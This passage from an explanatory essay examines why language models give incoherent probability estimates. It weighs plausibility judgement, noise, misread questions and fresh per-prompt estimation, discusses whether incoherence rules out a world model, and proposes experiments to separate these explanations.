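These studies were about whether one sentence follows from another, so they don't directly show how models assign probabilities. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) provides a more direct test, comparing the stated probabilities of versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with the probability of the sentence as text. The two correlated only weakly, with linear correlations from 0.07 to 0.19. The relationship was somewhat stronger but still modest after correcting for sentence length. So stated probabilities aren't just a measure of how likely a sentence is to appear. This doesn't rule out the wider explanation, however, because a sentence can be plausible without being common.

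### Probabilities of descriptions

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, describes how a judge who rates plausibility would produce numbers. Its central claim is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which depends on the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

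s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "a hurricane hits Florida" has support of 4 and its negation has support of 6. The judged probability is 4/10, or 0.40. "A major hurricane hits Florida" might bring to mind evacuations and famous storms, and so have support of 4.6 against 5.4 for its negation. Its probability is then 0.46, as in the invented chain. The calculation never compares the two claims, so the more specific one can get the higher probability, which breaks the monotonicity rule. A judge like this would still pass a negation test, because the probabilities of each claim and its negation add up to exactly 1.

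The theory also predicts that if three or more descriptions cover all the possibilities, their estimated probabilities will add up to more than 1. It further predicts that spelling out a claim's parts will raise its estimated probability, so "a major hurricane or a weaker one hits Florida" should get a higher estimate than "a hurricane hits Florida".

Li and colleagues found the first pattern in Jev, whose probabilities for the three labels added up to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities added up to less than 1, averaging 0.71. Neither system showed the second pattern. Both gave "the label is either Y or Z" a lower probability than "the label is not X", by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen, although the two statements mean the same thing here.

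This is evidence against applying support theory as a whole to these two systems. It is weaker evidence against the idea that models rate plausibility, because a phrase like "either neutral or contradiction" suggests no vivid story and so has little in it to mislead a model that rates plausibility.

### An answer to a different question

Potash found two unusually clear cases of models answering the wrong question. In one, a factory had recorded 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Batteries from the older line kept their capacity more often, and technicians had mostly charged them slowly. Models had to estimate the probability that a battery chosen from all 300 would keep its capacity if it were charged slowly regardless of its line.

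The answer must give each line its share of the 300:

0.54 × (110/139) + 0.46 × (22/57) = 0.605.

DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, the share of the slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity (132/196). This overstates the benefit of slow charging because most of those batteries came from the better line. In separate sessions, DeepSeek gave correct values for every part of the calculation. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging, answering 0.375 instead of 0.275.

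Neither noise nor plausibility would produce an answer that matches the answer to another question to four decimal places. Both models answered correctly for the other charging method, so the mistake didn't come from a general inability to handle such questions. It occurred on only one of the five items of this type.

Most cases are less clear. Orth and colleagues asked language models for the probability of statements such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". The TV will very probably be working whether or not Mark is wearing socks. On a 100-point scale, Qwen2.5-72B rated conditionals about 30 points higher when the first part supported the second than when it was irrelevant, other things equal. Its ratings changed little when it was asked how acceptable the statement was instead of how probable, so it may have been judging whether the statement was a sensible thing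 to say. People also rate relevant conditionals higher, and philosophers disagree about what the probability of a conditional is, so the 30-point gap isn't clearly an error.

In the hurricane chain, the most obvious misreading is to take "a hurricane" to mean one below major strength. The answers of 0.40 and 0.46 would then cover separate cases, and the probability of any Florida hurricane would be their sum, 0.86. But the model gave 0.85 for a hurricane anywhere in the United States, so this misreading would replace the six-point violation with a one-point violation, unless the model interpreted the national question just as narrowly.

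### A new estimate for each prompt

The fourth explanation is that the model has no stored probability for a Florida hurricane. It might draw on yearly counts of landfalls when asked about any hurricane, but on accounts of recent disasters when asked about a major one. Each answer could be reasonable given the evidence used.

This differs from noise because the same prompt may lead to the same evidence every time. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's answers to the stock-return questions were incoherent even though it nearly always repeated them.

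Estimating afresh can cause incoherence when the steps leave room for judgment. Someone who works out 17 × 24 each time gets the same answer, because the steps leave no such room. Potash's results fit this. On a synthetic problem with every number stated, the seven models' average gaps between direct and rebuilt answers were at most 0.055 in log-odds. On a fault-diagnosis problem with evidence given in words, six of the seven had gaps between 0.04 and 0.11. All seven had larger gaps on the conjunctions with verbal evidence, which took more steps.

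GPT-5's election answers also fit, since they conflicted mainly with answers that were no longer in its prompt.

This explanation accounts for more of the evidence from recent models than the other three, but it is also the least specific. "Whatever the prompt brings up" could include a plausible story, so a model might rate plausibility while making a new estimate. To be testable, the explanation has to specify what evidence each prompt would bring up.

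### Whether incoherence rules out a world model

If a language model drew all its answers from a single world model and used it correctly, the answers would be coherent. When they aren't, either no single world model produced them all or the language model used it incorrectly, and incoherence alone doesn't show which.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) gives some reason to suspect the first. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that don't exist, and the models did much worse when they had to take detours.

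One test in that study resembles a coherence test. Two routes to the same intersection should allow the same continuations, just as two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. The result shows that a model can answer ordinary questions very well without an accurate map. Similarly, good forecasts of single events don't establish that one picture of the world produced them.

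The failures show that the model's map of the city is faulty, and the detours show that the faults matter in practice. But the model nearly always proposes legal turns, so it has learned something about the layout, and its map may represent much of the city correctly despite the false streets.

Defenders of world models can also point out that people make similar errors. The participants in Costello and Watts's first experiment broke the conjunction rule in about half their judgments of Irish weather, but it would be odd to conclude that they had no picture of Irish weather. On average, their answers even satisfied the first identity, as coherent estimates would. Frequent violations are therefore compatible with knowledge of the subject, though this doesn't show that language models have such knowledge. People, too, may form some of their beliefs only when asked.

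Another reply is that a language model may have a good picture of the world but use it unevenly. An expert who has just read about a disastrous hurricane might overestimate the chance of another, then give the usual yearly figures when asked about all hurricanes. The expert has sound knowledge but used only part of it to answer each question. If someone pointed out the conflict, the expert could use the storm record to correct both estimates.

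That reply could excuse any contradiction unless it can be tested. If the reply is right, a model shown the conflict should use what it knows to correct its answers. In the hurricane chain, a model could change both answers to 43% without knowing anything about hurricanes. A model with good knowledge of past storms should move its estimates towards what the record supports, and reach similar numbers when another user raises the same conflict in a new session.

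"World model" might mean two things. One is a stored set of probabilities for all the claims a user might ask about. Persistent incoherence across sessions is good evidence against that, unless the model misreads the questions or misreports its probabilities. The other is organized knowledge, such as storm records and the geography of Florida, from which a model can work out probabilities. Incoherence is much weaker evidence against this, because a model can have the knowledge and fail to use all of it.

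The distinction doesn't help the users Andrews and Sarkar describe, who trust a forecast because they assume it comes from a coherent world model. If the answer about major hurricanes didn't draw on the model's information about hurricanes in general, that trust is misplaced, even if the information is somewhere in the model. How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap of 1.5 percentage points on Potash's problems would rarely affect a decision, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 20-point reversal on Russia's control of the Donbass easily could.

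### Coherent answers without a world model

Coherent answers don't show that a language model has a world model either. A forecaster who is certain of one outcome, or who ignores the evidence, can still be coherent. And if a model's earlier answers are in its context, it can keep later ones consistent by arithmetic alone.

Coherence is better evidence of a world model when these shortcuts aren't available. The answers should come from separate sessions, stay consistent when the wording changes, and change sensibly with the evidence. If a user adds that forecasters expect an unusually active season, the probabilities for both Florida claims should rise, but a major hurricane should still be rated no more likely than a hurricane of any strength. Even then, the model might get both estimates from the same simple rule.

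### Observations that would separate the explanations

The tests in the table use separate sessions, so that the model can't correct its errors by comparing its answers.

| Test | Plausibility | Noise | Different question | New estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a detail that improves the story but makes the event much rarer | Many reversals | Almost no reversals | No particular effect | Reversals if the detail brings up different evidence |
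| Repeat each prompt and average the answers | Reversals remain | Reversals shrink | Reversals remain | Reversals remain if each prompt keeps leading to the same evidence |
| Spell out what both claims include | Reversals mostly remain | Reversals remain | Reversals disappear | Reversals may change in either direction |
| Put the same records in both prompts | Reversals shrink if the model relies on the records | Reversals remain | Reversals remain | Reversals mostly disappear |

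The most useful experiment would vary plausibility and the gap in probability independently. Researchers could use base rates from historical records to write pairs of claims, each containing a general claim and a more specific version of it. The general claim would be either slightly or much more probable, and the added detail would either improve the story or be dull. If a model's single answers vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points, noise alone would lead it to rate the specific claim as more probable in about a quarter of the pairs that are five points apart, but in only about one in 400 of those that are 20 points apart. If such reversals were frequent among the widely separated pairs, but only where the detail improves the story, that would be strong evidence that the model rates plausibility rather than probability.

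Researchers could then rerun the widely separated pairs with the historical records in both prompts. If the reversals disappeared, the model might have been using different evidence for each estimate, or it might have rated plausibility only because it had nothing better to use. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could add the records to just one prompt, or add records irrelevant to both claims. If the reversals remained with the relevant records in both prompts, the model would be giving more weight to how plausible a story sounds than to the evidence provided.
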